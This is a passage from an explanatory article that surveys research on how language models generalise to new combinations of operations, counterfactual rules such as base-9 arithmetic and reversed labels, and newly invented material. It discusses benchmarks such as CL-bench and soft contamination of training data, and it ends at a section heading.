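There are 45 ways to choose two secret positions from ten digits, and each is a separate task. Models that gave only the final answer did slightly better than chance on unseen tasks, no matter how many other tasks they trained on. Other models also learned from the intermediate result, which is the first secret digit when there are two secret positions. With more positions, each intermediate result shows whether the secret digits so far contain an odd number of 1s. The models that learned from intermediate results became nearly perfect on unseen tasks as the number of training tasks grew.

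With 15 digits, training on 122 tasks was enough for over 95% accuracy on unseen tasks, whether the secret set had three positions or seven. There are 6,435 possible sets of seven, so the model could handle about 6,300 tasks absent from training, with fixed weights and only the examples in the prompt. The written steps help because they replace one choice among 6,435 sets with seven choices among 15 positions.

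Abedsoltan and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read the current secret position from the network's internal state at each step. The classifier was right 91% to 100% of the time. This suggests that the model works out each position from the examples before using it, although a classifier can find information that the network doesn't use.

Training on a few hundred tasks was also enough for chains of additions and multiplications with over 33 million possible tasks. Chains of translations, such as English to French to German, were harder. The number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, whereas the theory predicts that it grows with the logarithm of the length. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that errors accumulated from one translation to the next.

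### Combinations that only look new

In the parity experiment, different secret sets always give different functions. In other experiments, an unseen combination may compute a function that training already included. For example, stamping an invoice and then numbering it gives the same result as numbering it first. Pruthi and colleagues call two chains composition equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a given set.

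One study trained small transformers to apply chains of two to six operations to strings of letters. Each prompt listed the operations in order and gave a string. "Direct" models learned only from final outputs, while "step-by-step" models also learned from the output of each operation. Six different operations can be arranged in 720 orders, and the study used 576 of these for training and the other 144 for testing.

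The first set of operations was six random letter substitutions, each using a fixed table to replace every letter with another. No two orders of these substitutions gave the same function. Direct models got 0% of unseen chains right at every length from two to six, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect.

Pruthi and colleagues then padded the chains with an operation that does nothing. Direct models now did nearly perfectly on unseen chains as well. But "table 1, nothing, table 2" gives the same output as "table 1, table 2, nothing", so a model could succeed by reusing a function it had learned from a differently padded chain.

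A second set contained more ordinary operations, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels. Pruthi and colleagues varied the share of test chains that had an equivalent in training. With six operations, direct models got 0.4% of test chains right when none had an equivalent, 10% when half did and 78% when all did.

These figures use a very broad definition of equivalence, which counts two chains as equivalent if their outputs match on at least 1% of inputs. When Pruthi and colleagues instead required a match on 95% of inputs, accuracy was 84% on a test that supposedly had no equivalents in training. A benchmark can therefore greatly overstate how well models recombine familiar parts if its designers only check that the test chains never occurred in training. When training contained equivalent chains, even step-by-step models sometimes gave the right final output after wrong intermediate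 ones.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on predicting the outputs of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. They chose nine functions with six implementations each, then fine-tuned the model three times on equal amounts of data. One training set included none of these functions, another included four implementations each of five functions, and the third included four implementations each of all nine.

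Accuracy on the remaining implementations rose substantially as training included more of the functions. When training included none of them, accuracy was only slightly higher than the original model's. The pattern held when random strings replaced the function names, so the model wasn't simply matching names to outputs. Accuracy also improved on a few functions with no equivalent program in training, perhaps because other programs had a similar structure. Real programs differ in many ways at once, and Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence explains the whole gain.

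### Familiar parts in unfamiliar places

Training on most of the possible tasks isn't enough if the missing ones have something in common. Abedsoltan and colleagues showed this with parity tasks, each defined by three secret positions among ten digits, listed from left to right. They left out every task in which the fifth digit came second in the list. Training still included the other 100 of the 120 tasks, some with the fifth digit first or third, but accuracy on the missing tasks was 45.6%, no better than guessing.

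In another run, they left out every task whose secret set contained both the fourth and the sixth digit. Accuracy on those tasks was 96.2%, so the model could combine two parts that had never occurred together in training. However, it couldn't use a familiar part in a place where that part had never occurred.

Pruthi and colleagues measure such gaps with what they call module coverage, which is how well training represents each operation in the positions and next to the neighbours it has in the test. For positions, the shift is

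$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat P_{\text{test}}(T_j)\,\|\,\hat P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\big)$$

where $k$ is the length of the chain and $T_j$ is the operation in position $j$. Suppose the first step is always either converting or rounding. If converting comes first in 90% of training chains but only 10% of test chains, the KL divergence for that position is about 1.76. It is zero if the frequencies match, and infinite if the test puts an operation first that never came first in training. A similar formula covers pairs of neighbouring operations.

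Accuracy fell steadily as the position shift grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. The models were less sensitive to changes in neighbouring pairs. With the letter substitutions, accuracy fell little until the shift in pairs was extreme, which is consistent with the 96.2% accuracy for a single missing pair.

Part of the decline came from a loss of variety in the training data, because creating a large shift reduced the number of different training chains from 360 to as few as 50. Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained more models on equally few chains without any shift. After this correction, the effect of the shift itself was smaller for the more ordinary operations, but still significant.

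Pruthi and colleagues relate module coverage to two earlier conditions. Compositional support (Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) requires every part to occur in training in each role it has in the test. The missing second-place digit violates this condition. Connected support (Schug and colleagues, 2024) also concerns which parts occur together. For example, training might combine converting only with rounding, and stamping only with numbering. Every operation could then occur in every position, but nothing would link the two pairs, and a model might learn them in incompatible ways. The fourth and sixth digits in the parity experiment never shared a task, but both occurred with other digits, so they were still connected.

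Both are yes-or-no conditions on the support of the training distribution. Module coverage is a matter of degree and can be poor even when both hold. For example, an operation that comes first in one training chain in 10,000 has support in that position, but a model may learn little from so few examples.

### Written-out steps on changed tasks

Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on chains of two operations, then tested them on the same chains, on new combinations of the known operations, and on chains with an unknown operation. They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

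When the test chains were the same as in training, the models got the full chain right every time. They got 0.01% right on a new combination of familiar operations, and none when one or both operations were missing from training. The zeros are little evidence about recombination, because the prompt named the missing operation without defining it, so a human reader couldn't have answered either.

The new combinations are more informative. Zhao and colleagues scored the intermediate step and the final answer separately. In the table, "alphabet" replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, "shift" moves the first letter to the end of the string, and "reverse" writes the string backwards.

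| Chains in training | Test chain | Intermediate step right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| alphabet–alphabet, alphabet–shift, shift–alphabet | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| shift–reverse, reverse–shift, shift–shift | reverse–reverse | 100% | 9.2% |
| shift–reverse, reverse–shift, reverse–reverse | shift–shift | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| alphabet–shift | shift–alphabet | 0% | 100% |
| shift–reverse | reverse–shift | 0% | 0% |

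In the first row, the model did the first shift correctly and then failed at the second. Both operations had occurred in both positions in training, so only the pair was new. But whenever "shift" came first in training, "alphabet" came next. A model could therefore learn to ignore the name of the second operation in those chains, and Zhao and colleagues report that the models fell back on the most similar chain from training. This shortcut would have worked much less often in Pruthi's chains of two substitutions, because training contained 24 of the 30 possible pairs, and each first operation was followed by about four different second operations.

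The last two rows differ because only one pair of operations has composition equivalence, meaning that it gives the same result in either order. Moving letters along the alphabet and moving the first letter to the end is such a pair. The model applied these steps in the order it had learned instead of the order in the prompt, and still got every answer right. Order matters for "shift" and "reverse", so using the learned order gives the wrong answer. The model had seen all of these operations in training, but each in only one position.

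Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, which they tried to lengthen or shorten to four. Models trained on a fixed number of steps failed when that number changed. Small changes in format, such as an extra meaningless token, also reduced accuracy, especially when they affected the string or the names of the operations.

A little fine-tuning repaired the failures on new combinations. Accuracy on the unseen chains rose quickly when they made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. The network could apparently do the computation, but the prompt alone did not trigger it.

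Zhao and colleagues also derive an upper bound on error that grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. If no test chain occurred in training, that distance is 1, its maximum, and the bound is at least twice the largest possible loss. The bound therefore doesn't predict failure on new combinations, and the evidence for failure comes from the experiments. In a second theorem, success falls exponentially as more parts become unfamiliar, but the theorem assumes that each unfamiliar part multiplies the chance of success by a number below one, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

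In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke objects that the task is computation, not reasoning. Reasoning models consider several approaches and often change direction, but a model that applies two named operations has no such choices to make. He also argues that a network with about 600,000 parameters is too small for us to learn much from it about large models, and that people also reason poorly outside their field.

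The objection about model size is weaker now that a later version of the paper reports similar results for models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and similar trends in fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion. The comparison with people affects whether "mirage" is a fair word, but not whether a model will get a new combination right. A bigger problem for Zhao's conclusion is that the models learned from only one to three chains, too few to show what more varied training would do.

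*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence on how models handle new combinations of operations they have learned, such as reversing or duplicating. In each experiment, one operation appeared in training only on its own, never in a longer chain. When the models wrote out their steps, accuracy stayed high even on test chains of nine steps. Without written-out steps, accuracy was poor regardless of which operation was missing from the longer training chains.

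Models trained on chains of three steps, or on a mixture of three and five, also did well on longer chains. Models trained only on single steps did worse as the test chains got longer. Models therefore don't always fail beyond their training length, but the setups differ too much to tell which change made the difference. Pruthi's step-by-step models fell in between, doing well near their training length and worse further from it, mainly because changing the length also changed the operations' positions.

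### How errors add up

Even if a model can do every step, a long chain gives it many chances to fail. Tong and colleagues apply their theory of task inference to a task with zero prior probability that consists of $K$ supported steps. The prompt contains $N$ demonstrations that show every intermediate result. At each step, the model sees only the instruction and examples for that step, together with its own latest result. For enough demonstrations, they prove that

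$$\left| M(y \mid z) - p(y \mid x, t^\dagger) \right| \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(b_k e^{-a_k N} + g_k\right)$$

where $M$ is the actual model, $t^\dagger$ is the unsupported task, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are positive constants. Each step $k$ contributes the same two terms as in their bound for a supported task: an identification error that shrinks with more demonstrations, and the gap $g_k$ between the actual model and the ideal predictor. The total error is at most the sum over all steps, so one bad step can ruin the whole chain.

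If three steps have errors of 1%, 1% and 4%, the total error is at most 6%. With 100 steps that each have an error of 1%, the bound is 100%, so it rules nothing out. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9% increases this to about 90%.

Real errors may not be independent. If they all fell on the same 1% of invoices, the other 99% would go through all 100 steps correctly. A model that checks its work may also correct its mistakes, as Goedecke says reasoning models sometimes do. The 37% therefore illustrates how quickly small errors can accumulate, but it is not a forecast for any particular model.

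Further training can extend a model from short chains to long ones. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse tasks in which the same rule updates a state at every step, such as a stock count that changes with each delivery and sale. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each block of ten updates right, and errors in different blocks are independent, its chance of getting 100 updates right is one in 1,024. Reinforcement learning on the full problem would rarely find a correct answer to reward, which is a failure of response coverage.

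A curriculum instead starts with short problems that the model can often solve, and uses what it learns to build up to longer ones. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the original model then needs good response coverage only for the short problems, which is an exponentially weaker requirement. In another setting, the learner can request the correct state at any step. Requesting every state takes a number of requests proportional to the length of the chain, but with their curriculum the number grows more slowly than any power of the length.

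The proofs require a deterministic process in which the current state contains everything relevant from earlier steps. The procedure also changes the model's weights, so the result isn't about in-context learning. With fixed weights, a prompt can divide a long problem into blocks the model can already handle, but each block keeps its original error rate.

### Finding the steps

The bound from Tong and colleagues applies when the division into steps is already known. In practice, finding that division may be the hard part. If the prompt states the Thursday rule, the steps are nearly explicit, but examples can leave much more for the model to work out. In a five-step procedure with ten possible operations at each step, there are 100,000 candidate sequences to consider if the examples show only the first input and the final output. If they also show the result of every step, the model can consider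 the ten operations for each step separately, which makes 50 candidates in total.

The parity experiments gave the models this help. Every example in the successful runs marked where one step ended and the next began. The models worked out what each step did, but they did not have to discover that the task could be divided this way. Goedecke thinks Zhao's experiments also lack this choice between possible approaches.

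Dividing a task into poorly chosen steps can be worse than not dividing it at all. Tong and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to add six-digit numbers and then used seven-digit addition as the new task. One plan used only six-digit addition, one-digit addition, multiplication by ten and a step to combine the results. To add 1,234,567 and 2,345,678, for example, a model could add 123,456 and 234,567, multiply the result by ten, and then add the sum of 7 and 8. The other plan included seven-digit additions as intermediate steps, which the model couldn't do reliably.

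The probabilities of the correct outputs were more stable from step to step under the first plan. The second plan gave worse results than asking for the answer directly. These results fit the theory, but the comparison favoured the first plan, because the model had received 10,000 extra training examples for each operation in it and none for the seven-digit additions. The researchers also wrote both plans themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model could have found the better one.

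## Language models given rules that contradict their training

When the tile firm moves its second signature from Thursdays to Tuesdays, the model has to override an old answer, whereas training offers no ready answer for a new combination of steps. Researchers study such overrides by taking a task that models already do well, changing its rule in the prompt, and checking which rule the responses follow. A question is informative only when the old and new rules give different answers to it.

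In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) write a task as $f_w: X \to Y$, where $w$ stands for the conditions under which the task takes place. In ordinary addition, $w$ includes base 10. Switching to base 9 keeps the procedure (add the digits and carry when the sum overflows) but changes many of the answers.

Wu and colleagues don't claim that their altered conditions are absent from training. People write about base 9, but much less often than base 10. Success on such a test therefore doesn't show that a model can handle a condition with zero probability in training. Failure is more informative, since it suggests that even a little exposure in training may not be enough.

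### Reversed labels

Suppose a prompt lists film reviews with their labels swapped, so that "Dull from start to finish" is labelled "positive" and "A joy to watch" is labelled "negative". After several such pairs, the prompt ends with "The funniest film of the year" and leaves the label blank. The answer that fits the examples is "negative", but the model's training makes "positive" more likely.

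Early results suggested that models made little use of the labels on the examples in their prompts. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, each with two ways of extracting an answer, on 26 datasets. Prompts normally contained 16 examples, and replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all models.

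Random labels don't form a contradictory rule, however, because half of them are still right when there are two options. Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong, which reverses the rule on a two-label task. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples. The scoring used the original labels, so GPT-J would have lost far more if it had followed the examples instead of mostly keeping to what it learned in training.

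Larger models behaved differently. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels and gave 16 examples of each label. They too scored responses against the original labels, so a low score meant that the model had followed the prompt. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it always chose one of the two labels, it gave the reversed one 77.5% of the time. If it had read the inputs just as accurately and reversed every label, it would have scored 9.7%.

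Google's PaLM models reached scores as low as 31%, while small models rarely fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a learned association emerges with scale. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports the same tendency in other models but describes it partly as a weakness, because larger models are also more easily misled by wrong labels. The 32 reversed labels in a prompt could reflect either a new rule or a mistake.

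*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models use sentence structure correctly. It found that training data and methods explained more of the differences between models than size did, and that models trained on computer code generalised better.

Wei and colleagues also tested Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on tasks phrased as instructions. Its scores never fell below chance, even when every label was reversed. But when "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM model scored 9.6 points higher than the smallest PaLM model. Fine-tuning had made it better at learning a mapping from examples, so its trouble with reversed labels apparently came from the labels' usual meanings.

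Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute the sharp division between small and large models. They tested LLaMa and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the probability of each label after every example. Even the smaller models shifted probability towards the reversed labels, although the change was sometimes hard to see in accuracy alone.

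Kossen and colleagues found that accuracy on reversed labels rose above chance, but the models remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and further examples eventually stopped helping. Telling the models about the reversal helped only while the prompt contained few examples. When the labels were the arbitrary "A" and "B", the models learned them equally well whichever way they were assigned, more slowly than the ordinary labels but faster than the reversed ones.

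Nearly all the models could also learn to tell two of the paper's authors apart by their private messages, with better-than-chance accuracy. No training text could have contained the mapping from these messages to their authors, so it is hard to argue that examples only help a model recognise a task it already knows. The models may still have had a general ability to tell writers apart.

The plateau on reversed labels doesn't fit the simplest version of the Bayesian theory, in which enough examples outweigh any fixed initial bias. Kossen's prompts contained as many examples as the models could accept, and the gap remained. The examples therefore don't seem to fully cancel the habit's effect on the response.

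When the labels switched between ordinary and reversed halfway through a prompt, in either direction, the models favoured the more recent rule after seeing equal numbers of examples of both. Order shouldn't matter when inferring a single fixed rule, but favouring recent examples isn't necessarily a fault, because the rule may have changed. A clerk who saw second signatures on Thursday invoices last year and on Tuesday invoices this month would also give more weight to this month.

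### Addition in base 9

Researchers can also state the new rule explicitly in the prompt. In Wu's arithmetic test, the prompt contains an instruction to assume that all numbers are in base 9, with the digits 0 to 8, followed by a sum such as 27 + 35. In base 9, 7 + 5 is one nine plus three, so the model should write 3 and carry 1, which gives 63. A model that falls back on base 10 will answer 62.

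These results are for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on sums of two-digit numbers. For the comprehension check, the model only had to give the next number in a sequence, such as 20 after 18 in base 9.

| GPT-4's accuracy | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without a request for steps | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Answer with written steps | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
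| Written steps and 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| Comprehension check | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |

GPT-4 added more accurately in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closest to base 10. Bases 8 and 16 are more common in computing, so how often a base occurs in training apparently mattered more here than how much it resembles base 10. The gap between base 10 and base 9 widened with longer sums. When GPT-4 added four-digit numbers and wrote out its steps, its accuracy was 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9.

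Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models on eleven tasks and found that they were generally less accurate when the rules contradicted their training. One task used an invented programming language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of programs in Python and 24.8% in the altered language. In a logic task, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense, as in "All corgis are reptiles".

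Worked examples in the prompt reduced the gap between GPT-4's accuracy in base-10 and base-9 arithmetic from about 60 points to about 12, without any change to the weights. Wu and colleagues stress that they didn't close the gap and that the gains were levelling off by the sixteenth example, but GPT-4 could do most of the base-9 sums with their help.

### Why a model gives the wrong answer

A model can get a sum in base 9 wrong for three reasons. It may not have understood the stated rule, it may have understood the rule but defaulted to base 10, or it may have used base 9 throughout and made a mistake in the addition. The answer alone often doesn't show which of these happened, so researchers need a separate control for each.

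The comprehension check asks a question that depends on the new rule but takes very little work to answer. GPT-4 passed it 90% of the time in base 9, so misunderstanding can explain only a small part of its failures. The check does less to rule out misunderstanding for PaLM-2, another model in Wu's study, which passed only 53.5% of the time. Passing is also limited evidence of understanding, since a model may apply a rule correctly to one short question and lose track of it in a longer problem.

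To test whether a model's trained responses interfere with a new rule, an experimenter can keep the task but remove the familiar answer that competes with the correct one. For example, film reviews can be labelled "A" and "B" instead of with "positive" and "negative" swapped. If the model learns the neutral labels more easily than the swapped ones, its trained responses were part of the obstacle. A wholly invented rule also has no familiar answer, but it usually differs from the original task in other ways. Wrong answers can also indicate the cause of a failure. For 27 + 35 in base 9, where the correct answer is 63, an answer of 62 suggests that the model used base 10, while 64 looks more like an addition error.

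Wu's chess test shows why the pattern of errors matters. The model had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting positions. Every opening was legal under exactly one of the two setups, ordinary or swapped. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it was right 87.8% of the time in ordinary chess. If it had ignored the swap and applied the ordinary setup with the same skill, it would have scored about 12% on the altered version.

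GPT-4 scored 53.6%, although it always named the new starting squares correctly when asked. It would not have got that score by always using the old setup. It may have been guessing, or it may have used the old setup for about half the openings and the new one for the rest. The average score fits both possibilities, but GPT-4's individual answers could help to distinguish them.

One way to control for errors in execution is to help the model carry out the steps without telling it more about the rule, for instance by letting it use a calculator. Another is to test it on an equally difficult task under familiar conditions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their altered tasks may be harder than the familiar versions. For example, a model asked for a note of a well-known tune in an unusual key may have to recall the note in the usual key and then convert it.

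In base 8, asking GPT-4 to write out its steps lowered its accuracy from 82.3% to 60.2% even though the stated rule was the same, so how the model worked through the addition clearly mattered. Worked examples are a poor way to separate this from the habit of adding in base 10, because each one repeats the rule and also shows how to carry. The improvement they brought in base 9 could therefore have come from weakening that habit or from better addition.

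### Analogies in altered alphabets

Researchers studying analogies have argued over the same explanations. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m", replacing the last letter with the one that follows it in the alphabet.

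Letter-string problems may have been common in training, so critics changed the alphabet. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) used synthetic alphabets and larger steps between letters. Lewis and Mitchell's *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) moved between 2 and 20 letters to new positions and included the resulting alphabet in the prompt. If "e" and "m" trade places, the letter after "l" is "e". A model asked to replace the last letter of "i j k l" with the next letter in the alphabet should then answer "i j k e", not the "i j k m" that would be correct in the ordinary alphabet.

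Lewis and Mitchell gave these problems to GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and more than 250 people. On the simplest problems, people did nearly as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. On more complex problems, people and models did poorly with either kind of alphabet. The models usually passed comprehension checks that required naming the letter before or after a given one, so they could use the new order at least for that task.

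Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models' weakness was counting, not analogy. Finding a letter's neighbour in an unfamiliar alphabet requires keeping track of positions in a list. When GPT-4 was allowed to write and run code, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did. Without code, it did significantly worse, in line with the critics' results.

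This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had understood the problems. Code can carry out a procedure, but GPT-4 still had to work out which procedure to use, and that required understanding the altered alphabet and the relation between the strings.

The result doesn't fully separate poor execution from habit, though. Running code removes the habit along with the counting, because a program that looks up positions in a printed list isn't influenced by the ordinary alphabet. A better control would number the letters in the prompt and withhold the code, which would remove most of the counting but leave the habit in place.

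Lewis and Mitchell came closer to isolating execution in another test, which replaced the letters with non-letter symbols in a stated order. The models had no alphabet to fall back on, yet their accuracy again dropped sharply on simple problems, so some of the failures must have had a cause other than alphabetical habit. Difficulty with counting alone doesn't easily explain the failures either, because in the comprehension checks the models could usually find a neighbouring letter when asked directly. They may have lost track when they had to find the relation, look up the letter and assemble the answer all at once.

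Accuracy can also drop when the rule hasn't changed. Lewis and Mitchell tested models and people on grids of numbers with one missing entry, which they had to work out from the pattern. Moving the gap from the bottom right corner to a random place sharply lowered the models' accuracy but not people's. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either, so an unfamiliar layout can evidently be a bigger obstacle than unfamiliar content.

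### Artificial rules with many examples

The experiments on altered rules mostly used short prompts and familiar material. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) used artificial tasks with up to 100 examples, so that models had to rely less on what they already knew. The study tested four models, including GPT-4o, on nine tasks and collected 1.89 million predictions from each. The tasks included deciding whether a string contains an even number of zeros and whether a path through a maze is valid.

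De Wynter tested rules that didn't contradict training, and kept each rule the same while changing which inputs occurred in the test (covariate shift). The examples in the prompt came from one random process, and the test inputs came from processes that differed from it by increasing amounts, in four steps. Some prompts also had random words in place of the written instructions.

Accuracy generally improved with more examples and was highest with 50 to 100. With many examples, the random words reduced accuracy only slightly, so the models were learning these tasks mainly from the examples. None of the prompts contained an instruction that contradicted its examples, so this doesn't show that a model would ignore such an instruction.

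Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. With the best type of prompt for each task, it averaged 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string but only 63% for checking a path through a maze, although the same simple kind of machine can solve both. The models scored at most 20% on calculating the balance of a vending machine. Accuracy also fell as the test inputs became less like the examples. The decline was steepest for prompts that asked for written reasoning, at about 1.4 percentage points per step, compared with 0.4 for prompts that contained only examples.

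De Wynter concludes that in-context learning counts as learning in the mathematical sense but is not a robust form of it. The differences between tasks are better evidence for this than the effect of the shift, which is 1.4 points per step, or only about 6 points over the whole range. Ordinary learning algorithms, such as decision trees, beat the models' average performance in half of the tasks, but they had 2,000 training examples, while the prompts had at most 100. Some of the lowest scores also reflect answers in the wrong format, which counted as errors. With two examples and no instructions, the models averaged 9% on a yes-or-no question about mazes, far below chance.

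All of these results come from older models, and none come from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. De Wynter did not test reasoning models but conjectures that they would do better on the artificial tasks while remaining inconsistent and sensitive to shifts. The 2023 scores are a poor guide to how a 2026 model would do in base 9, because worked examples removed most of GPT-4's deficit and longer reasoning might do the same. Reversed labels could be harder to overcome, because choosing between "positive" and "negative" takes almost no calculation, so better execution would not necessarily help.

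## Language models given newly invented material

A rule that contradicts most of a model's training data may still appear in that data, since people do write about topics like base 9 arithmetic. To test how a model handles a rule that was absent from its training data, researchers invent material or choose something so obscure that hardly any of it is online. The results mean little unless the material was in fact absent, which is hard to check when developers keep their training text secret.

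### How to check that something was absent

The simplest way to test a model on material it hasn't read is to write something new. If a lawyer makes up the laws of an imaginary country this week, no existing model can have read them. But newly written text can still contain familiar rules. The imaginary laws may require two witnesses for a will, as many real laws do, and a model could then answer correctly without using the prompt.

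Researchers catch such cases by asking the same questions again without the material. A model that still answers correctly didn't need it. If the model fails, its earlier answer depended on the prompt, but the rule may still have appeared in its training data. For example, a model can't name the person who signs the tile importer's invoices without the procedure manual, even if its training text described a thousand firms with the same signing rule.

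Researchers can also search the training text for the material. If that text is secret, they have to search a public collection and assume that private ones are similar. Most searches look for shared strings of words, so they miss paraphrases. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool for finding near matches in very large collections. It lists 36 test questions that only a near-match search flagged as contaminated, meaning that the collection contained the question or something close to it.

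Two problems can be the same without sharing any wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. Soft contamination is training on such duplicates. They looked for it in about 260 gigabytes of training text for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their data. For each test question, they selected the training examples with the most similar embeddings and had a language model judge whether these were duplicates.

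Researchers found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of Python exercises, and for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of harder programming problems. Standard filters, even combined, removed only 11% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% of those for MBPP.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the text and the judge missed some duplicates. That claim is less secure for CodeForces, where false alarms could inflate the figure. With 100 candidates for each question, a false-alarm rate of 1.4% would flag at least one candidate for 76% of questions, even if there were no duplicates. The first judge's false-alarm rate was up to 5.5%, although a second model rechecked the pairs it flagged. The MBPP result is more robust, because 40% of the closest matches were duplicates.

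They also measured how much training on such duplicates raises accuracy. The search had found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, in Olmo's data. When they fine-tuned Olmo on rewritten versions of half the puzzles, accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. In a more realistic test, they included four rewritten versions of each puzzle in the first half among 10,000 training examples. In all three models tested, accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without the duplicates. Even in this test, half the benchmark had duplicates in the training set, and they made up 5% of it.

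Training on similar material thus improved the models' answers to puzzles they had never seen, even in rewritten form. In the tile importer example, those puzzles would be new invoices under a known rule. So even if a perfect search finds no copy of a question in the training data, the task may not be new to the model. It's less clear how far the benefit extends. Accuracy on a separate set of mysteries barely changed, but Olmo's accuracy on those was already close to chance. Training on MBPP duplicates also improved its score on a different set of programming problems.

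Models trained only on text from before a known date avoid some of this uncertainty, but most tests of invented material use commercial models. The test designers therefore have to rely on inventing material and on testing the model with the context removed.

### CL-bench

The largest of these tests is *CL-bench*, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published in February. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Experts wrote all of them, spending about 20 hours on each context. They invented some of the material, altered real documents and scientific definitions, and used niche or very recent sources. The inputs average 10,400 tokens, and the longest has 65,000. About half the tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones.

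| What the context contains | Tasks | Average input, in tokens | Tasks GPT-5.1 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, such as the laws of a fictional country | 663 | 8,300 | 25.3% |
| A system of rules, such as a new game or programming language | 566 | 12,200 | 23.7% |
| Procedures, such as a product manual | 471 | 8,500 | 23.8% |
| Data or a simulated environment, whose laws the model must work out | 199 | 16,700 | 18.1% |

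The experts also wrote 31,607 yes-or-no requirements, called rubrics, for judging the answers. Tasks have 16.6 rubrics on average, and an answer counts as correct only if it satisfies all of its task's rubrics. Dou and colleagues tested ten models in their reasoning modes, three times each. The models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved the most, at 23.7%, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fewest, at 13.2%.

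GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a random sample of 1,000 tasks when the contexts were removed, so nearly all of its successes with the context depended on what it read there. This is good evidence of in-context learning from stated material, and the low overall score doesn't weaken it. It is weaker evidence that the rules were new, because many rubrics require names, numbers and formats that nobody could guess without the document, even if its rules were ordinary.

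Even the wholly invented contexts mostly recombine familiar parts. Some define a programming language with its own syntax, which is a bigger change than Wu and colleagues made by numbering Python's lists from 1. But a new language may still have variables and loops, and a model that knows these from other languages only has to learn how the new one writes and combines them. The published score for rule systems also mixes these languages with games, mathematics and technical standards, so it doesn't measure how well models learn an invented language.

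### Whether laws in data are harder than stated rules

On tasks with data or simulations, the ten models averaged 11.8%, about 6 points lower than in the other categories. Dou and colleagues conclude that models find it harder to infer a law from evidence than to apply a stated rule.

Models did not always do better when the context stated the rules. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, more than its average in any category with stated rules. It solved 16.8% of those with observational data, and most models scored below 11% on simulated environments. These simulations often require the model to act within a described world, not only infer a law. Most models also scored below 15% on new mathematical systems, even though the context stated the rules.

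The inputs with data and simulations were also the longest, and every model did worse on longer inputs. Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks when the context had fewer than 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% when it had more than 32,000. Length may therefore explain part of the 6-point gap.

Even when the prompt states the rules in full, how hard they are to use also seems to depend on the task. Every model solved more than 29% of the questions about regulations, which mostly require finding the relevant provision and applying it. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max scored over 25 points lower on legal advice, which also requires weighing evidence and working out whose interests are at stake.

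### How much strict scoring lowers the figures

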